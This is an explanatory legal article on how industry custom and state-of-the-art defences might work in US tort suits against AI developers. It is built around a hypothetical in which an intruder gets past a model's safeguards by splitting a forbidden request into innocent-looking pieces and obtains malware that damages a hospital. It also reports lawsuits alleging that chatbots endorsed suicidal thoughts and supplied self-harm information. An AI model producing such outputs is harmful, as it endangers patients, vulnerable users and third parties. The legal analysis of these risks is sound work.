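# Industry Custom and "State of the Art" as Defences for AI Developers in US Tort Law

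## What do "industry custom" and "state of the art" mean in US tort law?

A company sued over an injury in the United States may defend itself by pointing to industry custom or the state of the art. Both defences belong to tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets an injured person claim damages for a civil wrong. The company can argue that it took the precautions its competitors usually take (custom), or that at the time nobody knew of the danger or had a workable way to prevent it (state of the art). Courts worked out how to treat these arguments in disputes over tugboats, asbestos, drugs and factory machines, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face tort suits too.

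A hypothetical dispute shows where each argument fits. In March a developer releases a general-purpose AI model, which its customers use over the internet. In September an intruder splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces to get the model to write a program that attacks a hospital's network. The program ruins the control units of the hospital's scanners. Replacing the units costs $8 million, and the hospital loses another $5 million in income while patients go elsewhere. The police never find the intruder. The hospital, which was never a customer of the developer, sues it, arguing that monitoring software that watches for requests split up in this way would have stopped the attack.

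### The claim in negligence

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. It is the hospital's most secure basis for a claim. In 2026, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan surveyed the alternatives in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The hospital has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

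The hospital must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. This is usually easy for physical harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The ruined scanners give the hospital a physical loss to sue over. If the intruder had only locked staff out of the booking system for a week and broken nothing, the hospital might have recovered none of its lost income, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances.

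Breach means that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution a reasonable company would have taken. Fathom, an AI policy group, says the usual considerations are how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome a further precaution would have been. Juries seldom get precise figures, but suppose the monitor would have cost $1 million a year and spared outsiders $4 million a year in expected losses. Leaving it out then looks unreasonable. If it would also have blocked a tenth of customers' legitimate work with the model, the answer is less obvious.

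To prove causation, the hospital must show that the attack would have failed or done less damage if the developer had run the monitor. It must also address the intervening act of the criminal who carried out the attack. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that misuse by a third party cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some courts have protected manufacturers, including gun makers, even from suits over foreseeable misuse. Public warnings by AI companies about this kind of misuse would help the hospital show that it was foreseeable.

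Damage, the last element, is the loss itself. The same article gives an example close to the hospital's, in which someone builds a destructive computer worm with a model that its developer had neither tested carefully for misuse nor given reasonable safeguards. The article treats liability in this example as plausible under existing law, but notes that there was little or no case law on general-purpose models to confirm this.

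Custom and the state of the art both bear mainly on breach. But if the state of the art meant that nobody could have known about a danger, the danger was also unforeseeable, which can undermine duty and causation as well.

### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think training and releasing the most capable general-purpose models could conceivably qualify as such an activity, but note that courts hesitate to recognize new ones.

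Product liability, the law on harm from defective products, is the more likely route. The hospital can use it only if a court accepts that the model is a product and not a service, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled that question for software. The hospital must then show that the model was defective. Courts recognise three kinds of defect, and the usual reference for them is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. State courts can choose whether to follow it.

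A manufacturing defect is a departure from a product's intended design, according to the definition reproduced in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. An AI equivalent might be a corrupted copy of a model that ran in one data centre without its safety filter. Liability for such a defect is strict. It applies because the copy was not what the developer meant to supply, however carefully the developer worked.

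A design defect is a flaw in the product's intended design, so every copy has it. Under the Restatement test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The hospital would propose the same model with a monitor attached as the alternative design. Not every state uses this test. Some courts consider what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, and others weigh its risks against its usefulness.

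A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. A claim based on one would be the hospital's weakest, because a notice to the developer's customers would never have reached the hospital, and the intruder would have been very unlikely to follow it.

Words such as "reasonable" and "foreseeable" bring much of negligence law back into claims over design and warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability as a mixture of strict and near-negligence standards, in proportions that vary by state. This mixture matters for a developer's defence because other firms' practices and the limits of existing knowledge would be largely irrelevant if the only issue were the condition of the product.

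### Two answers and three senses

The developer would first argue that it did what other firms do, and would call witnesses to say that in March no rival ran a monitor for split-up requests. This is an appeal to industry custom, which is what firms in a trade usually do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

The second answer, "no one knew of this danger or could have prevented it", combines two separate claims. The developer may have known in March that split-up requests could get past its safeguards, but had no workable monitor. Or the monitor may have been easy to build, but nobody had yet seen a reason to build it.

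Lawyers call the second answer a "state of the art" defence, but they sometimes use the same name for the first. In *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, a 2012 review of product cases, the law professor Richard Ausness found courts using the phrase for common practice in an industry, for the published standards of independent bodies, for government regulations, and for the technology and knowledge feasible when the product was made. Spradley, in *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability*, sorts the evidence in much the same way. Because written standards and regulations can serve as proof of what firms do, what they could do, or what they knew, only those three senses need to be kept separate.

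One meaning of "state of the art" is prevailing industry practice, which is the same as custom. Some courts have accepted this definition, but according to Ausness, most reject it because custom refers to what manufacturers have achieved, while the state of the art refers to what they could have achieved.

"State of the art" can also mean the safest feasible technology, which is its main meaning in design cases. The technology must be one that would have worked, whether or not any firm had adopted it. Ausness distinguishes an idea from a feasible device using Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which could not have left the ground without a light engine, and the steam-driven sphere of Heron of Alexandria, whose contemporaries knew that steam could turn a wheel but could not build a useful engine. Even a working miniature may prove little, since devices often behave differently at full size.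 A research paper describing a monitor that caught split-up requests on a small laboratory model would therefore not by itself show that the developer could have run one across millions of conversations a day. Most definitions in this sense cover only technical feasibility and not whether people would have bought the safer version, an omission that Ausness criticises.

The remaining sense is the limit of scientific knowledge, meaning what anyone could have discovered about the risk at the time. It matters most in claims over warnings, because nobody can warn of a danger that is beyond discovery. It can also be hard to say when a danger became known. For example, one team might demonstrate the splitting trick on an obsolete model in January, a second team might repeat it on a current model in May, and the developer's own testers might reproduce it in August. Reasonable people could pick any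 of those three months.

The choice between these meanings can decide the argument. Suppose that in March no rival had a monitor, but banks had long used similar software to catch fraud spread over many small payments, the developer could have adapted it cheaply, and researchers had already published the technique. The developer met the state of the art if the term means prevailing practice, but not if it means feasible technology or scientific knowledge. An expert's testimony that the model "met the state of the art" therefore tells the jury very little unless someone specifies which meaning is intended.

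### Evidence or a complete defence?

Custom and the state of the art are usually evidence that the jury weighs with everything else when it decides whether the developer was careless or the product defective. They are seldom complete defences, which defeat a claim once proved, however strong the rest of the plaintiff's case. The classic authority on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats. The role of the state of the art has been more contested. In *Beshada* (1982), New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos makers argue in their defence that the danger was unknown at the time.

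The most recent survey, *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026), covers 107 reported cases in which courts discussed industry standards. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive in the defendant's favour, and non-compliance alone rarely established liability. The sample is small and comes from keyword searches, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the analysis, which Hurwitz then revised. Still, Ausness had reached a similar conclusion about the state of the art from older product cases, finding that most courts treat it as one factor among several.

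If custom were a complete defence, a developer with undisputed proof of what its rivals did could ask the judge to end the case before trial. Because custom is only evidence, that proof will often have to go before a jury, so the developer must pay for a trial or settle to avoid one. Custom can also be used against firms that fall short of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If most rivals had been running monitors in March, the hospital's lawyers, rather than the developer's, would be calling witnesses about industry practice.

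Legislatures can give compliance more weight than judges do. Some state statutes create a rebuttable presumption in favour of a product that met certain government standards. Hurwitz and Lu also describe a Michigan provision that went further and, with listed exceptions, protected the makers of federally approved drugs outright.

### Which date, and which state?

Courts assess both industry custom and the state of the art as of a past date. In negligence cases, the jury judges the developer's conduct by the circumstances in which it acted. In product cases, the usual reference point is the date of manufacture or sale. The trial may come years later, when every developer runs a monitor and leaving one out looks absurd. Fathom sympathises with the juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its tests and safeguards reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy.

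Courts partly guard against hindsight. Hurwitz and Lu found that they are wary of a later standard as proof of what an industry knew earlier, but more willing to admit it as proof that a safer design was feasible. If an engineering body published a standard for monitors two years after the attack, the hospital could not simply infer from it that developers had understood the danger in March. It might still use the standard as evidence that a monitor could have been built.

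With AI, the parties can dispute which date counts. A car leaves the factory once, but the developer in the example may have finished training in January, released the model in March, updated it in July and repaired it in October. Hurwitz and Lu say courts have yet to settle which date to use for constantly updated systems. They expect plaintiffs to present later repairs as proof of feasibility, and developers to reply that this would punish them for making repairs. The hospital would want the jury to look at September, when some rivals might already have had monitors, while the developer would want it to look at March.

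Where the hospital sues also matters, because each state has its own tort law. States differ, for example, on who bears the burden of proof, and the party that bears it loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. As of 2012, Ausness counted Arizona, Iowa, Louisiana, Missouri, Nebraska and New Hampshire among the states whose statutes make the manufacturer prove the state of the art. Under the traditional approach, the plaintiff has to prove the defect, usually by showing that a safer alternative was feasible.

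States also disagree about what a jury may hear. California courts admit evidence of industry custom in design cases for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. Pennsylvania courts exclude evidence that a product complied with industry standards or government regulations when the maker offers it to show that the design was not defective, reasoning that it concerns the maker's conduct and not the product. A Pennsylvania jury hearing the hospital's design claim might therefore never learn that no other developer had a monitor in March either, though it probably would if the hospital sued in negligence.

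## Does following industry practice protect an AI developer from a negligence claim?

Following industry practice only partly protects the developer in the hospital's lawsuit, because the jury may decide that the whole industry was careless. Lawyers usually trace this rule to *The T.J. Hooper*, although the facts of that case are less clear-cut than the rule.

### The tugs without working radios

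In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal up the Atlantic coast. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge before New York, around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, and both barges sank on March 10, after the tugs had rescued the crews. The owners of the coal sued the barge owner, who blamed the tugs.

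Four other tugs had set out the same afternoon with similar tows, and all four had sheltered behind the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the captains, and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose*, whose set was home-made, admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

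In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the federal radio law did not cover tugs of this type, so the trial judge, Coxe, had no statute to apply and relied on custom. One captain had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe found that their use was almost a universal practice. The tug owner therefore lost for falling below the trade's usual practice.

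Learned Hand, writing for the appeal court in *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), reached the same result by different reasoning. He thought it unfair to speak of a general custom, because only one company equipped its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. Coxe had counted the radios on board, whoever had bought them, while Hand counted only the owners who supplied them.

Hand then held that the lack of a general practice did not excuse the tug owner. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts ultimately decide what prudence requires, and some precautions are so imperative that an entire trade's neglect of them is no excuse. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave crews twice-daily warnings of dangers they could not learn about in any other way.

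This went further than the case required. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, and that in such a case a court can side with the more careful owners. *The T.J. Hooper* is therefore a poor example of a court condemning a universal practice, though lawyers often cite it as one. Even Hurwitz and Lu say the custom was not to carry radios, though neither judge found such a custom.

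The ruling technically rests on unseaworthiness, a maritime law term for a vessel's unfitness for its service, rather than on negligence. Coxe held that the tugs were unseaworthy, and Hand's closing lines attribute the loss to "this unseaworthiness". A developer's lawyer could therefore argue that the famous passage has no authority in an ordinary negligence suit. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because Hand reasoned throughout in terms of prudence and diligence and cited *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer*, a Supreme Court case in which Oliver Wendell Holmes had already stated the same principle for negligence. State courts have since adopted the principle as well.

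Hand's narrower point might help the hospital more. If even one or two of the developer's rivals had run a monitor in March, the hospital could argue that they were right and the developer was too slack.

### Why falling below custom hurts more than matching it helps

The leading modern case on custom arose in July 1976, when a bathtub door made of ordinary glass shattered and severely cut Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in a New York apartment building. Trimarco's expert testified that shatterproof glass had come into common use for bathtub doors since the early 1950s. The landlord's own manager agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords had customarily fitted it whenever they replaced a door. The jury found for Trimarco, an intermediate court dismissed his claim, and New York's highest court revived it.

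In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), Judge Fuchsberg wrote for the court that following an accepted practice "may establish due care", while ignoring one "may serve to establish liability". Neither is conclusive, because the jury must also be satisfied that the custom itself is reasonable. The American Law Institute's Restatements of tort law take the same position. Under the Restatement (Third), complying with custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither settles whether the defendant was negligent.

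Departing from custom usually hurts a defendant more than complying helps, even though these rules look even-handed. Fuchsberg's reasons for taking custom seriously help explain why. A custom reflects the judgement and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the business a chance to learn of it. All three reasons count against a firm that omitted a precaution its rivals took. If its rivals omitted the precaution too, the firm can appeal only to their shared judgement, which carries little weight if none of them had considered the danger or if they all skipped the precaution to save money.

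A custom does not have to be universal. In Trimarco v. Klein, Judge Fuchsberg required only that it be fairly well defined in the same business, so that the defendant knew or should have known of it. Since few companies train frontier models, the practice of three or four might be enough to establish a custom.

Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that courts treat technical standards in much the same way. In a 2022 negligence case, a federal court in Michigan treated a national electrical code as relevant, but not binding, in deciding whether a power company had taken due care. In another, a Washington appeals court rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care.

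A jury can add punitive damages to compensation to punish a defendant. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts have generally refused to award them against defendants that complied with standards, because compliance tends to show that the defendant did not consciously disregard safety. A developer that followed industry practice might therefore lose the case but owe far less than a reckless one.

The survey cannot show how often a defence based on custom succeeds, because it leaves out cases that settled and sorts reported decisions by type instead of counting who won. Some of its citations are also wrong. One footnote presents "collective and cumulative learning" as a quotation from *The T.J. Hooper*, but the phrase does not appear in Hand's opinion. Another combines a Pennsylvania case and a New York federal case into a single Michigan decision. The main finding still holds because it agrees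 with *Trimarco* and the Restatements, but a lawyer should read any case in the survey before relying on it.

### Weighing the precaution itself

If custom does not settle what was reasonable, a jury needs another way to judge the missing monitor. Hand (1947) supplied the best-known one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, fifteen years after the tugboat case. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier while a tug's crew was moving boats nearby, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The employee who should have been watching the barge had gone ashore, and Hand had to decide whether its owner shared the blame.

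His test compares the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Since most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, it is more useful to compare the burden with the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

Suppose an attack written with the developer's model could spread through hospital networks across the country and cause $2 billion in losses. A monitoring programme, including staff to review its alerts, would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of such an attack by half a percentage point. It would prevent $10 million a year in expected losses (0.005 × $2 billion), twice its cost. Omitting the programme would be unreasonable under Hand's test, even if no rival had one.

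If the programme cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the saving would fall to $2 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it. The programme would break even at a reduction of a quarter of a point. If it also blocked legitimate work worth $6 million a year to customers, the total burden would rise to $11 million, and the half-point reduction would no longer justify the programme.

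Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented attack to within a quarter of a percentage point. The two sides' experts would probably give estimates on either side of the line, and the jurors would look for firmer evidence. Custom then regains much of its influence, because the choices of other informed firms are some evidence of whether the programme was worth its price. Hand himself left room for custom. He held that the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, but left open whether custom should decide the matter at night.

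### Could developers claim the deference that doctors get?

Medicine is the main exception to the rule that custom is only evidence. A doctor generally meets the standard of care by doing what competent members of the profession do, and expert witnesses tell the jury what that is. This is partly because jurors cannot easily judge medical decisions for themselves. Doctors also answer to licensing boards, which can discipline them whether or not a patient sues.

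Courts occasionally override even medical custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test people that young. A 1998 Vermont decision cites both *Helling* and Hand.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi examined whether AI developers should get similar treatment. He argued that deference to custom suits work that is essential and dangerous, and on which experts disagree too much for a court to impose one rule. He doubted that AI work qualified, because society did not yet depend on it and experts in modern machine learning seemed likely to converge on common methods. He preferred strict liability for the near term. Later, courts could apply the malpractice standard to questions on which experts still disagreed, and ordinary reasonable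 care to the rest.

The claim that society can do without AI is less convincing in late 2026 than it was in 2024, which helps developers somewhat. But Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not belong to a licensed, self-regulating profession, and courts may be less willing to presume that what AI companies do is reasonable. For now, a developer that asked for the doctors' rule would be asking courts to defer to an industry that lacks doctors' professional discipline. Sharma (2025) proposes turning AI engineering into such a profession, and doubts that changing the standard of care alone would do much to reform how companies build AI.

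### Epstein's defence of custom

Law professor Richard Epstein made a broader case for deferring to industry custom in a 1992 article on the history behind *The T.J. Hooper*. He argued that firms and customers who deal with each other repeatedly have good reason to agree on precautions worth their cost, because prices and contract terms make them bear the cost of both safety and accidents. A judge, in his view, sees a single accident in hindsight and knows less about the trade. By this reasoning, if radios were worth having, barge owners could have demanded them or hired tugs from the company that equipped its tugs with them.

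This argument seems reasonable for shipping contracts, but it does not fit the hospital, which bought nothing from the developer and had no say in its safeguards. Leaving out the monitor saves the developer money and gives its customers a cheaper or more convenient model, while outsiders bear the risk. A practice that grows out of such bargains will tend to give outsiders too little protection. Epstein himself confined the argument mainly to people who deal with each other. It would be stronger against a business customer that had chosen a less closely monitored version of the model at a lower price and then suffered a loss.

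### What is the custom among frontier developers?

A developer that relies on custom must first show that the custom exists. The leading companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they look for and the safeguards they intend to apply. But practice is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine companies and gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, xAI a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. It also concluded that even the leaders were retreating from earlier commitments.

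The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades reflect its own view of good practice. Still, the spread of grades resembles what Hand found among the tugs, where some owners had taken the precaution and others had not. If the leading developers drop a safeguard, a plaintiff loses some current evidence of custom but can still cite the developers' past use of it to show that it was practical.

A custom is harder to prove for something as specific as a monitor for split-up requests. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, AI development is so opaque that companies' own safety claims are difficult or impossible to check. Both the hospital and the developer might have to obtain internal records from the developer's rivals through the court to learn what those rivals were running in March.

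*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey 2024), a primer for developers and policymakers published by the research organisation RAND, accepts that courts give some credit for following industry custom. But it warns that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they do not use industry-leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and robust safeguards against misuse. A developer that follows this advice would compare itself with the most careful firm in the industry, not the average one.

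Written standards are easier to prove than unwritten habits. Developers are most likely to cite the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both are voluntary and mainly concern process. A certificate under the ISO standard would show that the developer had a system for finding and handling risks, but not that the system had dealt sensibly with split-up requests.

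Voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law, as *Catastrophic Liability* argues, but only in the sense that a jury may hear about them. Choi argued more cautiously on the legal website Lawfare in September 2024 that compliance with well-made standards could be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though not automatic proof of it. Hurwitz and Lu are more doubtful because they think that custom gets its weight from accumulated experience and that AI standards are too new to contain much of it.

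### Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A statute can turn a common practice into a duty. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act (2025) imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

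Breaking a safety statute can prove negligence without further argument about what was reasonable. Lawyers call this negligence per se, and it applies when the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. A standard example is driving at night without lights. In their Lawfare article, van der Merwe and colleagues say courts often treat such a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

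The breach of a statute also has to be relevant to the carelessness that the plaintiff alleges. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that practising medicine without a licence was not enough to show that the defendant had treated a patient carelessly. The statute must also cover the defendant's conduct. The jury in *Trimarco* had heard about a New York law requiring safety glass, but the law applied only to doors installed after July 1973, and Trimarco's door was older. The same court therefore ordered a new trial, even though the evidence of custom was strong enough to support the verdict.

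A late incident report would probably not help the hospital much, unless it concerned an earlier attack of the same kind and a prompt report would have alerted hospitals. The hospital would have a better argument if the developer had promised in its published framework to monitor for split-up requests and had not done so, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks.

Even then, negligence per se might fail. SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The hospital lost $13 million, so a court could reasonably conclude that the legislature had a different kind of harm in mind. The broken promise would still be useful as ordinary evidence, since Hurwitz and Lu found that a firm's departure from its own safety practice can count towards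 negligence when it increases the risk. Awkwardly, a vague framework would therefore give future plaintiffs less evidence than a precise one.

Complying with either statute would help the developer's case much less than a breach could help the hospital's. Courts generally treat statutory duties as a minimum, and a reasonable company may have to do more. Publishing a framework and filing reports on time would show that the developer took its legal duties seriously, but the jury would still have to decide whether the developer should have run the monitor. A legislature can enact a safe harbor that shields compliant firms from some liability, but SB 53 has none for tort suits.

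## Is it a defence to product liability that no one knew of the danger or had a safer design?

It is a defence in most states, within limits. A maker that could not have discovered a danger is usually not liable for failing to warn of it, and a plaintiff who cannot describe a workable safer design usually loses a design claim. New Jersey's highest court rejected the defence in warning cases in 1982. It gave up most of that position two years later, but its 1982 reasoning is still the fullest argument against the defence.

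### Beshada and the undiscoverable danger

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp*, Pashman (1982) wrote for a unanimous court in six lawsuits by workers exposed to asbestos and by survivors of workers who had died. Some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s, and the makers had allegedly given no warning before the 1960s. The makers replied that doctors had until then believed the danger was confined to asbestos textile mills, where workers breathed far more dust. A federal judge in Texas, however, had attributed knowledge of the danger to the industry from as early as the mid-1930s. Because the plaintiffs wanted the defence struck out before trial, Pashman assumed that the makers were right about the history and considered only whether it would excuse them.

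Pashman held that an asbestos maker could not escape strict liability by showing that no one had known of the danger. The jury judges the maker's conduct in negligence but the product itself in strict liability, and asbestos sold without a warning was unsafe whatever anyone knew at the time. New Jersey already held makers liable for dangers they could have discovered but had reasonably missed. Following the torts scholar Page Keeton, Pashman saw no sense in making a firm pay for a risk that only a genius could have discovered while excusing it for an equally great risk that nobody could have discovered.

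He then gave three policy reasons. The first was that makers can insure against injuries and include the cost in their prices. The makers objected that nobody can price a danger that nobody has predicted, and that the cost would raise everyone's premiums. Pashman saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost to leaving it with the victims. This is a good argument for compensation, but it would apply to almost any product injury, so we cannot use it to decide where liability should stop.

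His argument about research is stronger. The state of the art at any time depends partly on how much an industry has spent looking for dangers, so a firm that could plead ignorance would gain from not looking. The argument fits frontier AI better than it fitted asbestos, because independent doctors could examine asbestos workers, while only the developer and those it invites can test a model before its release.

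The last reason was the difficulty of deciding at trial what was knowable in a given year. Each side would need experts to speculate about what scientists could have found with the methods then available. If the industry had spent too little on safety, the experts would also have to guess what proper spending would have revealed. Pashman doubted that jurors could follow this and feared they would instead ask whether the maker was to blame.

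*Beshada* concerned only failure to warn, though lawyers often cite it for design defects too. In a footnote, Pashman said his reasoning might extend to missing safety devices, such as seat belts, but expressly left the point undecided. The monitor the hospital wanted is a safety device. A year later, in *O'Brien v. Muskin*, the same court allowed state-of-the-art evidence in a design case about a swimming pool.

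### The retreat from Beshada

*Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) involved the antibiotic Declomycin, which had turned a child's teeth grey. The New Jersey court now held that a maker has to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it sold the product. It limited *Beshada* to its facts without overruling it. The court still favoured plaintiffs by expecting a maker to know what an expert in the field would know, and by requiring the maker to prove that the information had not been available.

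The New Jersey legislature went further in 1987. Under its product liability statute, a maker is generally not liable for a product's design if, when the product left its control, no practical and technically feasible alternative could have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. This defence has a narrow exception for egregiously unsafe products of little or no use. For warnings, the statute requires what a reasonably prudent person would have provided, including for dangers that the maker discovers, or should discover, after the sale.

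California's highest court considered the same question in another asbestos case. Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked around insulation at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*, Panelli (1991) held that makers may defend a warning claim with evidence that the risk was neither known nor knowable when they sold the product. Without that limit, he wrote, a maker would become "the virtual insurer of its product's safe use". He also relied on an earlier California drug case, where the court worried that firms would hesitate to develop new products if later scientific advances could increase their liability.

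*Anderson* kept the strict liability warning claim distinct from ordinary negligence. A maker that knew of a risk and reasonably judged it too small to mention might win in negligence but can still lose in strict liability, because the plaintiff has to prove only that the risk was known or knowable and that the warning was inadequate. A developer could not defend against such a claim in California by showing that its rivals also gave no warning.

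### Safer designs and the evidence a jury may hear

Design claims are different because the maker may have known of the danger. Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff must show that there was a reasonable alternative design. According to the official comments, the plaintiff's expert need not have built a prototype, and a jury may accept the alternative even if no manufacturer had adopted it or considered it for commercial use. But an alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury is not enough if it would have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Suppose the hospital's monitor would also have blocked security staff at other hospitals from using the model to find weaknesses in their own networks. The developer could argue that the monitor would have made hospitals less safe overall.

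Panelli noted in *Anderson* that a plaintiff in California can rely on either consumer expectations or a weighing of risks against benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This burden could decide a case about a monitor whose effectiveness nobody had measured.

*Kim v. Toyota* (2018) arose under the second test. William Kim was badly injured when his 2005 pickup truck left a mountain road, and he argued that Toyota should have made electronic stability control standard. The jury heard that no competitor had done so on its pickups, and found for Toyota. California's highest court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that competitors' choices may reflect their own research into how to balance safety, cost and usefulness, but that a manufacturer cannot use those choices simply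 to show that it behaved as well as everyone else.

Pennsylvania's highest court reached the opposite result in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023). Michael Sullivan, a carpenter, fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold. The trial judge did not let the maker show that the scaffold complied with federal workplace rules and an industry standard, and the jury awarded $2.5 million. The high court upheld the exclusion because a product can meet every standard and still be defective. California's rule seems better suited to AI, because the main dispute will often be whether a safeguard was practical, and other developers' attempts to build one are useful evidence of that. However, jurors may mistake an industry's shared neglect for an informed choice.

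*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) comes closest to testing these arguments on software that acts for its user. In 2019 a Tesla on its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. It killed Naibel Benavides and injured her boyfriend. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering body, so the driver had to supervise it at all times. That classification helped Tesla blame the driver, but SAE's scale only describes how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system, and sets no requirements for a safe design. The plaintiffs could therefore still argue that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not meant for.

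Tesla also maintained that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Under a Florida statute, juries in design cases must consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, but the federal jury still put a third of the fault on Tesla. The damages against the company came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors do not give reasons, so we cannot tell from the verdict how much weight they gave the industry classification.

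### Is an AI model a product?

None of this helps the hospital if the model is a service rather than a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who used the Character.AI chatbot app, killed himself.

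In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards as matters of design. The hospital's complaint about a missing monitor would also concern design, though a developer might reply that the harm came from the program its model wrote.

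Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which includes a statement from Garcia's lawyer, welcomed the order as a step towards holding companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the order did not find that the product was defective. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. A trial judge's order does not bind the courts of other states or other trial judges in Florida.

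California's trial courts offer a less encouraging precedent for plaintiffs. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict product liability claims against social media platforms but let negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the first such trial ended in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. So plaintiffs can win over software design without settling whether software is a product. If judges treat AI models the same way, the hospital will be left with its negligence claim.

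### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

A San Francisco court may answer this question. In February 2026, the Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The best-known suit against the company comes from the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence, so the negligence claims could survive if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

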